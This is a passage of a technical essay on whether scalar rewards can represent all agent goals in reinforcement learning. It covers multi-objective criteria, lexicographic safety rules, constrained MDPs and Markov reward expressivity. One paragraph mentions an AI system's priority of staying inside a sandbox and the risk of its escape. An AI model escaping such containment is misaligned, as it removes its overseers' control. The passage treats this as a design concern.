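Whether the coin flip is better than the mixed site depends on when we apply the utility function. Write G for the vector of totals from one run, u for the utility function, and E for the average over chance. Researchers use two criteria:

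- Scalarised expected returns, or SER, is u(E[G]). It averages the vectors first and then applies the utility function to the average.
- Expected scalarised returns, or ESR, is E[u(G)]. It applies the utility function to each run and then averages the results.

With u as the smaller of the two totals, the four policies score as follows.

| Policy | Average return | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| First site | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
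| Second site | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed site | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

SER ranks the coin flip first, and ESR ranks it joint last. They can differ only because u is not a weighted sum.

ESR is already the expected value of one number, so it poses no problem for the representation claim. The taxi's designers used ESR when they turned their vector rewards into scalar ones.

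By contrast, no scalar reward can reproduce SER's ranking, however much history the reward depends on. Let the total reward be a for a season at the first site, b for one at the second and m for one at the mixed site. SER ranks both single-mineral sites below the mixed site, so a and b must both be less than m. The coin flip's expected reward, (a + b)/2, must then also be less than m. But SER ranks the coin flip above the mixed site, which requires (a + b)/2 to be greater than m.

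SER violates the independence axiom. Under SER, the two single-mineral sites are equally good, so independence requires that replacing one with the other inside a gamble leave the gamble's value unchanged. A gamble that gives the second site on both heads and tails is worth 0. If heads gives the first site instead, the gamble becomes the coin flip, which is worth 5 under SER.

This is easy to miss because SER also ends with one number for each policy. Vamplew and colleagues write in their 2024 paper that both criteria "provide a scalar value which defines a total ordering over policies". Under SER, though, that scalar belongs to the policy as a whole. No single season is worth 5, and a learner that collects its reward season by season cannot earn that value.

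Allowing coin flips also changes the argument about concave regions. Roijers and colleagues show that, if we compare average returns, every policy in a concave region is dominated by some random mixture of policies on the outer edge of the front. Anyone who accepts SER and allows randomness therefore has no use for the mixed site, and needs only the policies that weighted sums can find, plus a way to mix them. But a weighted sum still gives the agent no reason to mix, because with equal weights the first site, the second site and the coin flip all score 5.

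### When the average is the right thing to value

Roijers and colleagues recommend SER when the same user will run a policy many times and the returns accumulate, and ESR when a policy will run only a few times or each run serves a different person. In their drug treatment example of the second case, a policy might give one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next little relief with few side effects. The average over patients could look excellent even though each patient had a bad result. Roijers and colleagues add that tossing a coin to choose a patient's treatment may be inappropriate in itself.

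Hayes and colleagues give the more everyday example of a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals make up for late ones, and the commuter can reasonably judge a route by its average journey time. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter should judge each journey separately.

In the flexible case, the employer cares about a total built up over many days, so we could treat the whole year as one run and apply ESR to it. Suppose that in the mine example the clients care only about how much they have received after several seasons, and the agent tosses the coin afresh each season. After two seasons, the smaller total averages 5 tonnes under the coin flip, compared with 8 at the mixed site. After ten seasons the figures are about 37.7 and 40, and after twenty they are about 82.4 and 80. Over a long enough run, the coin flip therefore also scores higher under ESR. The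 agent could do better still by alternating between the two single-mineral sites, which gives (10, 10) every two seasons without any gamble.

So when returns accumulate, SER is a convenient approximation to ESR over a longer run, and a single number can represent the preference. That number is the smaller of the totals at the end of the whole period. The representation claim fails only for someone who wants to apply SER to a single season whose imbalance won't be offset later.

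It is harder to see why anyone would prefer the coin flip to the mixed site. An owner who follows SER does, because the coin flip is worth 5 by that criterion and the mixed site is worth 4. Suppose the coin lands heads, and the equipment has not yet left. The first site is now worth 0 and the mixed site is still worth 4, so by the same criterion the owner should cancel the plan. The same happens if the coin lands tails, so this owner would choose to toss the coin and then refuse to act on either result.

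The best reason to stick with the toss is fairness. Two clients with equal claims might accept a fair coin even though one will get nothing. Hayes and colleagues describe a loose test of fairness called Lorenz dominance, which sorts a vector from its smallest entry upwards and compares the running totals. The mixed site's (4, 4) becomes (4, 8), either single-mineral site becomes (0, 10), and the coin flip's average of (5, 5) becomes (5, 10). The coin flip therefore dominates all three sites if we judge it by its average. But the clients always end up with a result that becomes (0, 10), which neither dominates (4, 8) nor is dominated by it, so the test no longer favours the flip over the mixed site if we judge it by what they actually receive.

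A defender of scalar reward can represent the preference for a fair toss by making the toss part of the history. The reward could be 5 for a single-mineral season that followed a fair toss and 0 for one that the owner simply chose. The coin flip then has an expected reward of 5, which is higher than the mixed site's. But the history must record the odds as well as the toss, since a coin that favoured one client nine times in ten would not be fair. Describing outcomes more finely could also explain away almost any violation of independence, so the theorem still holds but rules out very little.

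Mertens and colleagues argue that a single problem can call for several criteria. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, while the month's total and the average over months or years each do a different kind of harm. They trained agents with a separate algorithm for each criterion. The ESR agent rotated the workers so that each stayed near the monthly limit, while the SER agent protected the two more skilled workers and "sacrificed" the third.

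Some of this difference may come from the algorithms rather than the two criteria. By the paper's formula, a worker exactly at the monthly limit scores 0.5, so three workers near it score about 1.5 in total. Two workers well below the limit can score nearly 2 between them, even if the third scores nothing. This holds under either criterion, so the ESR agent probably missed a policy that scores higher under its own criterion. The experiments also used only three random seeds, and the paper calls them an illustrative proof of concept.

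Their general point about time scales is sound, but it requires only a utility function over histories. A record of several years contains every daily dose, every monthly total and the long-run average, so a single number assigned to the whole record could take account of all three. Finding such a function and training an agent on it would be difficult, and Mertens and colleagues want new algorithms to address that difficulty.

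### What multi-objective researchers concede

Most researchers who favour vectors do not deny that a utility function exists. Roijers and colleagues argue for what they call the utility-based approach. It starts from the premise that somebody eventually selects one policy and, in doing so, reduces its vector of returns to a single utility. They say this may happen entirely inside the user's head, "but it nonetheless occurs". They contrast their approach with an older one that assumes the Pareto front is the solution.

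Hayes and colleagues advise designers to start by gathering information about the user's utility and deciding whether the policy may act at random. Designers then use both to derive the set of policies that could be optimal, choose an algorithm to find that set, and let the user pick if more than one policy remains. For a mine owner who sells at market prices that are not yet known, the set would contain only the two single-mineral sites. For the owner with two clients and no coin to flip, it would have to include the mixed site.

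This premise concedes a lot to the scalar side. Roijers and colleagues present three situations in which converting a vector problem to a scalar one is "impossible, infeasible, or undesirable". Conversion is impossible, they say, when the weights are unknown at the time the agent has to learn, but it becomes trivial once the weights are known. It is infeasible when users can't state their trade-offs, though they allow that it may still be possible in principle. If a new railway would spoil a view, someone could price the view by the fall in nearby house prices. Conversion is undesirable when everybody knows the utility function but the converted problem is too hard to solve. All three situations are compatible with the representation claim, and they are mainly reasons to doubt that designers can specify the number in advance or train an agent on it.

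An engineering example from Hayes and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study used a scalar reward that covered both aims implicitly and got acceptable results. The second tried several explicit utility functions and found some policies that were better. Each of those functions also produced a single number, so the comparison supports thinking carefully about how to combine objectives but gives no reason to doubt that a suitable scalar reward exists.

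The 2024 paper by Vamplew and colleagues extends the utility-based approach to problems with only one objective. In one of its examples, a mining company earns money for each unit it extracts but pays a penalty if the total falls short of its contracts. The company's utility depends on only one quantity, but it is nonlinear because it drops suddenly below the contracted amount. Whether utility is linear is therefore a separate question from whether reward is a scalar or a vector.

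## Two safety rules that break the theorem's conditions

The taxi's designers could put collisions and late arrivals on one scale because they could name a chance of a collision that was exactly as bad as a late arrival. Other designers might refuse to name such a chance and ask for a safety rule instead. Under a disaster-first rule, the agent makes disaster as unlikely as possible and compares rewards only between equally safe options. Under a harm limit, the agent earns as much reward as it can while keeping average harm within a set level. The disaster-first rule breaks the continuity axiom, and the harm limit breaks both continuity and independence, so no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function can represent either rule.

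### Disaster first

Suppose the designers prefer a punctual arrival to a late one and a late one to a collision, but won't accept any added chance of a collision for the sake of punctuality. Consider a gamble that gives a collision with probability ε and a punctual arrival otherwise. The designers prefer this gamble to a late arrival if ε is 0, but prefer the late arrival if ε is even one in a trillion. This violates continuity, which requires some value of ε at which they are indifferent between the two.

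If a collision is worth 0 and a punctual arrival 1, the gamble is worth 1 − ε. A late arrival must be worth more than 1 − ε for every positive ε, so it must be worth at least 1. But it must also be worth less than a punctual arrival, so no utility satisfies both conditions. Setting the collision at minus infinity doesn't help, because every gamble with any chance of a collision would then be worth minus infinity, and a one-in-a-trillion risk would rank equally with an even chance.

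Perhaps some cleverer function, one that doesn't average over outcomes, could still put the gambles in the right order. A short proof rules this out. For each probability p strictly between 0 and 1, take two gambles that both give a collision with probability p. Otherwise, one gives a late arrival and the other a punctual one. Suppose a function f gives every gamble a real number that respects the disaster-first order. Then:

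1. For each p, the punctual gamble gets a higher number than the late one, so there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. If p is smaller than q, both gambles at p are safer than both gambles at q. The interval for p therefore lies entirely above the interval for q, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and no fraction lies in two intervals, so each p has a fraction of its own.
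4. Fractions can go in an endless list, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot. There are too few fractions, so f does not exist.

The proof needs only three outcomes, because their probabilities can vary continuously. It also makes no assumption about what the reward depends on, so giving the agent more memory would not help. Skalse and Abate prove a narrower result, that no Markov reward reproduces a lexicographic ranking of policies if at least two of the objectives matter and neither repeats or reverses the other.

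A single number can hold both quantities. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* points out, a square contains exactly as many points as a line, so one could pack a pair of numbers into one, for instance by alternating their digits. The packed number keeps all the information but can put options in the wrong order. A safety level of 0.25 and a reward of 0.71 would become 0.2751, while a safety level of 0.26 and a reward of 0.10 would become 0.2160, a smaller number for the safer option.

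### Two numbers in order of priority

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner generalized the utility theorem by dropping continuity. If there are finitely many outcomes, preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by giving each lottery a list of expected utilities. Of two lotteries, the preferred one has the higher value at the first entry where their lists differ. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

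This result supports only one kind of vector reward, a list in strict order of priority. Someone who keeps completeness, transitivity and independence needs such a list if a single number isn't enough. Combining the entries in a way that neither a single expected utility nor a priority list can reproduce means giving up at least one of those three axioms as well.

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list must be. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* adds an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. If continuity holds among the safe outcomes, two numbers are enough. A safe outcome gets (0, v), where v is its ordinary utility, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery with a 1 per cent chance of disaster and a 99 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 50 averages (−0.01, 49.5). The first entry is minus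 the probability of disaster, and the second ranks equally safe lotteries.

The paper then extends this to agents that act step by step, assuming that past events don't change preferences about what comes next. Suppose the agent earns 10 now, then faces a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and earns 20 more if it stays safe. From the next step on, the utility is (−0.1, 18). Including the 10 earned now adds only 9 to the second entry, which gives (−0.1, 27). A run that ends in disaster is worth (−1, 0) whatever it earned earlier, so the 10 counts only in the 90 per cent of runs that stay safe. The total of 27 is 90 per cent of the 30 that a safe run earns.

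An agent that maximises such pairs behaves much like an ordinary one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* proves that some policy is best from every starting state and never needs to act at random. Designers could therefore make that policy optimal in a given environment with a scalar reward for following it, though such a reward has the drawbacks described earlier. The proof assumes that the agent discounts every entry, so it doesn't directly cover an undiscounted probability of disaster over an endless run.

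### How large a penalty is enough?

A defender of scalar reward can reply that nobody needs the exact order. If we score each policy by its expected reward minus K times its probability of disaster, a large K should put safety first in every case that matters.

This works if differences in risk cannot be too small. Suppose that any two policies with different probabilities of disaster differ by at least 0.001, and that no two policies differ by more than 100 in expected reward. Then any penalty K above 100,000 reproduces the disaster-first order exactly. If one policy is safer, its expected penalty is lower by more than 100, which outweighs any difference in reward. If the two are equally safe, the penalty terms cancel and the one with the higher expected reward ranks first.

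If differences in risk can be arbitrarily small, no fixed penalty K will always make the scalar agent choose the safer policy. With K at one million, a policy that adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster loses 50 points in expectation. If it also earns 100 more in reward, the agent prefers it. Raising K to one billion leaves the same problem at smaller risks.

An environment with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap in risk between them, and a large enough penalty reproduces the whole ranking. If the agent may mix policies at random, the gaps can be arbitrarily small, and no penalty reproduces the whole ranking. But a large enough penalty still selects the right best policy, since a mixture can't score higher than the best policy in it.

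But designers need to know the smallest gap to choose the penalty, and that gap changes from one environment to the next. The disaster-first rule is the same everywhere. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* accepts both points and allows that a simpler scalar reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Skalse and Abate leave open how much an agent could lose, at worst, if designers approximate a multi-objective task with a scalar reward.

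### Does anyone rank options this way?

Hardly anyone seems to rank options by a disaster-first rule when the numbers are spelled out. A parked taxi is less likely to collide with anything than a moving one, so designers who literally put avoiding collisions first would rank leaving it in the garage above every trip. Anyone who sends the taxi out accepts some chance of a collision in return for transport.

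*Beyond Scalar Rewards* gives two further cases. In one, an agent's first priority is to reach a goal and its second is to get there quickly. If it followed that order literally, the agent would take an extra year to raise its chance of success by one in a billion. In the other, an AI system's first priority is to stay inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. The second case is more persuasive, because people may well think that no amount of useful work could make up for an escape. Still, the surest way to prevent an escape is never to switch the system on. The paper says that objectives that "cannot be traded off" may be less common in practice.

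Another difficulty is that the rule considers reward only when two options are equally safe, which an agent that learns from experience can never establish. Even a million trips without a collision are compatible with a collision risk of about three in a million per trip. If the agent goes by its estimates, one option will nearly always look slightly safer, so reward will almost never affect its choice.

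Designers can allow some slack, so that small differences in risk count as ties, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* mentions an existing algorithm that relies on this. But slack has to be defined carefully. Suppose differences of up to 0.001 count as ties, and there are three policies:

| Policy | Probability of disaster | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.0008 | 50 |
| Bold | 0.0016 | 100 |

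In pairwise comparisons, moderate beats cautious on reward and bold beats moderate on reward, but cautious beats bold on safety. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if the designers measure slack from the safest available policy. Every policy with a risk of up to 0.001 is then safe enough, and the agent picks moderate, the most rewarding of these. But the rule is then a limit on harm rather than a disaster-first rule.

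Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering, so the representation claim is false for anyone with such preferences. Their point is weak evidence against scalar reward in practice, because most people who say that safety comes first probably mean a very large penalty or a limit.

### A limit on average harm

Limits are much more common. Researchers model them with constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's environment, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version has several reward functions, and the agent maximises the expected return from one while keeping the expected return from each of the others at or above a set threshold.

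Suppose a chemical plant has a permit that limits its average emissions, and an agent chooses how to run each batch. We describe a batch by the pair (output, margin), where the margin is the permitted emissions minus the actual emissions. A normal batch gives (4, 0), a fast batch (10, −1) and a clean batch (0, 1). The agent has to maximise expected output while keeping the expected margin at 0 or above.

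If the agent must choose between normal and fast, it chooses normal, because fast breaks the limit. Now suppose a fair coin is flipped first. On heads, the plant must run a clean batch for maintenance, and on tails, it runs whichever option the agent chose. The average is (2, 0.5) if the agent chooses normal and (5, 0) if it chooses fast. Both averages are within the limit, so the agent now chooses fast, because 5 is more than 2. Mixing the same chance of a clean batch into both options has reversed the agent's preference, which violates independence. If the coin lands tails, the plant exceeds its permitted level, and the clean batch that was supposed to offset this never runs.

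Continuity also fails. If we add a slow batch that gives (3, 0), normal is better than slow, and slow is better than fast. But any mixture of normal and fast, however little fast it contains, breaks the limit and ranks below slow, so no mixture is exactly as good as slow.

Bowling and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that constrained problems can violate both axioms. Since independence fails, no scalar reward can reproduce the plant's ranking, even one that depends on the complete history. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* shows that this failure is also why the best policy under a harm limit may have to act at random. The best policy under a disaster-first rule never has to, because such rules keep independence.

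The reinforcement learning theorist Csaba Szepesvári had raised constrained problems as a challenge to the reward hypothesis a few years earlier. His *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only one step counts. Each action yields a pair of numbers. The first is the reward to maximise, and the second must average at least 0. On the left, the agent can stay for (0, 0) or cross to the right for (1, −1). On the right, it can only stay, for (1, 1).

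Suppose the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8. If it always stays there, it averages (0.2, 0.2). If it always crosses, it averages (1, −0.6), which breaks the limit. The best policy is to cross a quarter of the time, which gives (0.4, 0), twice the reward of the best deterministic policy. But if the probability of starting on the left is 0.6, the agent should cross two-thirds of the time. The best policy on the left therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start somewhere else.

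This never happens with a scalar Markov reward, which always has a best policy that is the same for every start and involves no chance. It also leads to the problem the mine owner had with the coin flip. Once the agent knows it is on the left, the expected margin from crossing is negative. If the designers apply their limit again at that point, they will forbid crossing, even though their plan had the agent cross a quarter of the time.

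### Why no fixed price will do

An obvious way to turn a limit into a scalar reward is to penalize emissions at a rate λ, so that each batch scores its output plus λ times its margin. When λ is 4, the fast batch scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the other two score 4, so the agent always chooses fast and breaks the limit. When λ is 6, the clean batch scores 6 and the other two score 4, so the plant produces nothing. When λ is exactly 5, fast and clean both score 5 and normal scores 4.

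The best policy within the limit is to mix fast and clean batches equally, which averages (5, 0). At a price of 5, these two batches score highest, but as with the mine's coin flip, every mixture of them gets the same score, and so does running fast batches all the time. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right price is enough "the scalarization fallacy". He compares it to rock-paper-scissors, where every strategy does equally well on average against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play leaves that opponent nothing to exploit.

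His remedy is to raise the penalty while the policy breaks the limit and lower it while the policy is within the limit, as the agent improves its policy in small steps under the current penalty. He argues that the penalty has to adapt faster than the policy. In a simulation with a single state and two actions, where the correct policy was to choose each action half the time, the agent settled on that policy when the penalty adapted faster, but kept swinging from one extreme to the other when the policy adapted faster. He says that nearly all published methods of this type make the mistake of adapting the policy faster, but also that he has not seen a complete analysis of his own version.

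Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints, but he doesn't advise researchers to abandon scalar methods. A constrained method can use a learner that maximises one number as its main component, so he thinks progress on the simpler scalar problem will help with the constrained one.

### Rewards that change during training

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) takes the same approach further, despite its apparently opposite title. It studies goals that depend on how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. The goal is to minimize some convex function of these frequencies, meaning one whose graph curves upward like a bowl or is flat. Harm limits are a special case, as are imitating an expert and exploring an environment evenly. Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and the original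 *Reward is enough*.

Suppose a robot exploring two rooms should divide its time equally between them. If a and b are its shares of time in each, the designers can ask it to minimise a² + b², which is smallest when both are one half. No fixed reward for being in each room can express this goal, for the same reason that no fixed price worked for the plant.

A changing reward does better. Suppose the reward in each room is −2 times the share of time the robot has spent there so far, which is the negative of the function's slope. If the robot has spent 80 per cent of its time in the first room, the rewards are −1.6 and −0.4, so it goes to the second. As the shares even out, the rewards do too, and the overall split approaches one half. At every stage the robot maximises one number per step, as an ordinary learner does. The general method treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses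 the policy and the other keeps adjusting the rewards.

Skalse and Abate outline a related method for goals that are smooth functions of several expected returns. The learner changes its policy in whichever direction improves the function fastest. By the chain rule, each step is the same as it would be for a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that change as the policy does.

Reward is enough for these problems if "reward" means one number per step that the trainer may revise as learning goes on, but not if it means one fixed function of states and actions. Zahavy and colleagues use the first meaning in their title, and say in their abstract that, under the second, not all goals "can be captured in this manner". The critics' denial uses the second meaning, so it and the title are both true, and no disagreement about these problems remains.

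The changing reward doesn't rescue Sutton's hypothesis, because the designers expressed what they want in the function a² + b², not in any of the rewards. Somebody had to write down that function before anyone could calculate the rewards. The result supports the more modest claim that a learner that maximises one number at a time can be part of a system that pursues goals no single fixed reward expresses.

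### Are such rules goals, and do designers need them?

Bowling and colleagues reply to Szepesvári that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". Their version of the hypothesis holds only for preferences that meet the axioms, whereas Szepesvári takes it to cover any problem people want an agent to solve, including those that require it to stay within a limit.

This part of the dispute is verbal, because it disappears if we ban the word "goal", as Chalmers recommends. Both sides accept that people pose constrained problems, that the resulting rankings can violate independence, and that no scalar reward reproduces such a ranking. They differ only over whether to call what the plant's owner wants a goal. The reply shows which assumption the counterexample breaks, but it gives designers no reason to stop setting limits.

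Whether designers should be able to state such rules is mostly a question about the specification claim. The best argument that they should is that people often know a limit without knowing how to trade one goal against another. The plant's owner can read the emissions limit in the permit, but would have to guess that one unit of emissions is worth five units of output. Szepesvári gives the examples of a government that wants to contain a virus while keeping the economy going, and a robot that must maintain a success rate while running cheaply. Skalse and Abate add that most algorithms that learn rewards from people's behaviour fit a scalar Markov reward, so they start from a false assumption whenever those people are following such a rule.

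However, an agent that takes a limit on average harm literally gets no credit for being safer than the limit requires, so it will use up the whole margin whenever that earns any extra reward. It may also have to act at random. Szepesvári grants that this is hard to justify in applications such as driving, because random decisions are difficult to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. If designers forbid randomness, even finding out whether any policy meets the limits becomes NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

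Many real limits avoid these problems because they apply to what actually happens, not to an average over what might have happened. If an inspector adds up the plant's emissions at the end of each year, the designers can treat the year as one run and set its utility to total output, minus a large fine if emissions exceed the permit. This is an ordinary utility function over histories. An agent that keeps a running total of emissions can alternate fast and clean batches to average 5 units of output without tossing a coin. A limit on the expected harm of a single run is harder to defend, since it would let the plant exceed its permitted level half the time as long as lower emissions in the other half kept the average within the limit.

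Designers can also keep a rule out of the reward. Szepesvári describes safety filters, which check each action and change it if necessary before it reaches the environment. The agent then maximises a scalar reward in an environment that includes the filter. But somebody still has to design the filter, and a safety rule that is hard to express as a reward may be just as hard to build into a filter.

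A tool that accepts limits can be useful even to designers whose preferences satisfy the axioms. They can enter the permit level and let training adjust the penalty per unit of emissions, which will settle near 5 if the method works. They can then ask whether they would give up five units of output to avoid one unit of emissions. If they would give up only two, the limit is stricter than their preferences, and they have learned something about the penalty they couldn't specify at the start.

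## A task that depends on earlier choices

No scalar reward can represent the disaster-first rule or the limit on average harm, however much history the reward takes into account. Other impossibility proofs are narrower because they cover only Markov rewards, which depend on just the current state and action. The simplest of these uses two states and two actions, and appears in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both that paper and *Reward is enough*, published the same year.

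### Tea on one shelf, coffee on the other

The original example has no story, so suppose a shop robot moves back and forth between two shelves, starting at the left one, and restocks each shelf it reaches with tea or coffee. The owner wants tea on one shelf and coffee on the other, and doesn't mind which goes where. The robot's state is just the shelf it is at. If we name the left shelf's product first, the owner accepts the policies tea–coffee and coffee–tea, and rejects tea–tea and coffee–coffee.

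A Markov reward gives one number to each combination of shelf and product. Let L(x) be the reward for putting product x on the left shelf, R(y) the reward for putting y on the right, and γ the discount factor. The return of a policy is then

V(x, y) = L(x) + γR(y) + γ²L(x) + γ³R(y) + … = [L(x) + γR(y)] / (1 − γ²).

If we add the returns of the two acceptable policies, each of the four rewards appears once. The same happens with the two unacceptable policies, so

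V(tea, coffee) + V(coffee, tea) = V(tea, tea) + V(coffee, coffee).

Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal, each with a return of M. The two returns on the right-hand side must then add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too.

This happens because a Markov reward lets the agent choose its best action state by state. If tea–coffee is optimal, tea is a best choice at the left shelf. If coffee–tea is also optimal, coffee is a best choice there too. The two products therefore tie at the left shelf, and by the same reasoning they tie at the right, so every combination is optimal. Abel and colleagues note that no change to the discount factor or to how actions move the agent between states removes the problem.

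An owner who doesn't mind which shelf holds which drink could reward tea on the left and coffee on the right, and the robot would learn an acceptable policy. But this reward ranks coffee on the left and tea on the right last, below both policies the owner rejects. If the left shelf is too damp for tea, the robot will put coffee on both shelves.

### How common are such tasks?

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs of a fixed length. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction. Any direction is acceptable, and the state includes only the robot's position.

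They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. For each relevant policy, it calculates how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so the task can be written as linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. Standard linear programming can solve these or show that they have no solution.

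To estimate how often tasks are expressible, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on every set. Their standard environment had a discount factor of 0.95, four states and three actions, which allow 81 deterministic policies. A set normally contained two of these. They varied the numbers of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the environment, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed. They plot the expressible fractions as curves and give no percentages in the text, but they report that the fraction was below one "in nearly all cases". It fell as the sets grew and as their policies became less alike.

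The fraction was higher when acceptable policies had to beat the others but did not have to tie for best. Suppose the shop owner accepts every policy except coffee–coffee. A reward of 1 for tea and 0 for coffee ranks the three acceptable policies above coffee–coffee. But no Markov reward can give those three equal returns, because the equation above would then give coffee–coffee the same return.

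Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived cases. That is true of tasks drawn at random, but people's tasks usually have a purpose, and two policies picked at random from 81 usually share none. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of real tasks are inexpressible.

### Remembering the last product

The shop's problem is solved if the robot's state also includes the last product it put out. The designers can then give it a reward of 1 whenever it chooses a different product from last time, and 0 otherwise, including on the first visit. With a discount factor of 0.9, tea–coffee and coffee–tea both earn 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, and the other two earn nothing. If the left shelf is too damp for tea, the robot does best by putting coffee there and tea on the right, which is what the owner wants.

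This reward is still one number per step, and it depends only on the current state and action, so it is a Markov reward over a larger state. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others resolved the original example similarly in 2022, using a simple procedure for constructing states.

In 2021, Abel and colleagues deliberately held the state fixed. Markov rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, and Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could learn from rewards that can depend in any way on the whole history, because the number of histories grows so fast. But the only part of the history this task needs is the most recent product, which is a single yes-or-no fact.

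### The fifth condition

The fifth condition mentioned earlier, which preferences must meet to have a Markov reward, explains what goes wrong in the shop. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference. Let t be a single step, A and B lotteries over histories, and t·A the lottery A with step t put in front of every history. Each step has its own discount factor γ(t), between 0 and 1. The condition is that for every A, B and t,

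1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A.

This is easier to read in terms of utility. If the preferences also meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, they have a utility function u, and the formula becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)].

Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on the step. The gap may shrink, but it can't change sign.

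The Markov reward theorem states that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward function r, a discount function γ and a utility function u that ranks lotteries by its expected value, with u = 0 for the empty history and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

If B is the empty history, the gap equation gives u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A), so the reward for a step is the utility of that step on its own. Applying this rule repeatedly to three steps gives their utility as r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). Ordinary discounting is the special case in which every step has the same factor.

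The shop owner's preferences break the fifth condition. Let A be coffee on the right shelf and B tea on the right shelf. After tea on the left, the owner prefers A, so the condition requires u(A) > u(B). After coffee on the left, the owner prefers B, so it also requires u(B) > u(A). Bowling and colleagues mention only one of these first steps when they explain the problem, but the contradiction needs both, since a reward could match either preference alone. Once the state includes the last product, "coffee on the right after tea" and "coffee on the right after coffee" are different steps and can have different rewards.

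### Work, play and two discount factors

The same failure can occur even when each objective has its own Markov reward. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play each day. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9 because its benefits come later. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares mostly about today's fun. The agent adds the two values with equal weights.

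| Plan | Value of work | Value of play | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 2.70 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 2.43 | 0.75 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays and puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst plan of the four.

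But today's plan doesn't keep the weights equal. For three days ahead, it multiplies the value of work by 0.9³ = 0.729 and the value of play by 0.5³ = 0.125, a ratio of about 5.8 to 1. When that day comes, an agent that adds the two values afresh weights them 1 to 1 again. A single discount factor can't reproduce this change because it would shrink both values by the same proportion, leaving their ratio unchanged.

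Playing today and working every day after has the same play value, 0.5, as working today and playing every day after. The two plans differ only in work, so adding a day at the start of both multiplies the gap between them by 0.9. The second plan has the same work value, 0.3, as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of always working and a 90 per cent chance of always playing. These two differ only in play, so adding the same day at the start of both multiplies the gap by 0.5. The fifth condition requires the same factor for both pairs, so it fails here.

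Pitis proves a general version. If the combined preferences meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, and rate two plans equally whenever they are equally good on every objective, then a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values. If the agent must also rank tomorrow's options the same way today as it will tomorrow, no such combination that depends only on the current state works for all objectives with different discount factors. If the discount factors are equal, an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards is enough.

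Multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor at every step fixes this, because the weights then change as the original plan requires. If we factor out 0.9 as the overall discount factor, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play is multiplied by 0.5/0.9 each day. Play is then worth 0.5 on the first day, about 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, while work is worth 0.3 throughout. The agent plays once and then works, as planned, and has to store only one extra number per objective.

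Pitis infers that scalarised methods are generally insufficient for combined preferences, but this repair also gives the agent one number per step. A vector reward would not solve the problem by itself, because the agent needs memory with either kind of reward. An agent that kept separate values for work and play, but added them afresh every morning, would procrastinate just like the one in the example.

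The repair also binds the agent permanently to its first day's preferences, which Pitis regards as a serious drawback when each day represents a generation of people. One proposed compromise gradually reduces the influence of past preferences. In a numerical example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, it keeps 90 per cent of its old weights at each step. It then plays once, works for 14 days, and afterwards plays every tenth day. Judged by the first day's preferences, this schedule is worth 3.105, compared with 3.2 for the plan that never changes.

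### What a vector adds

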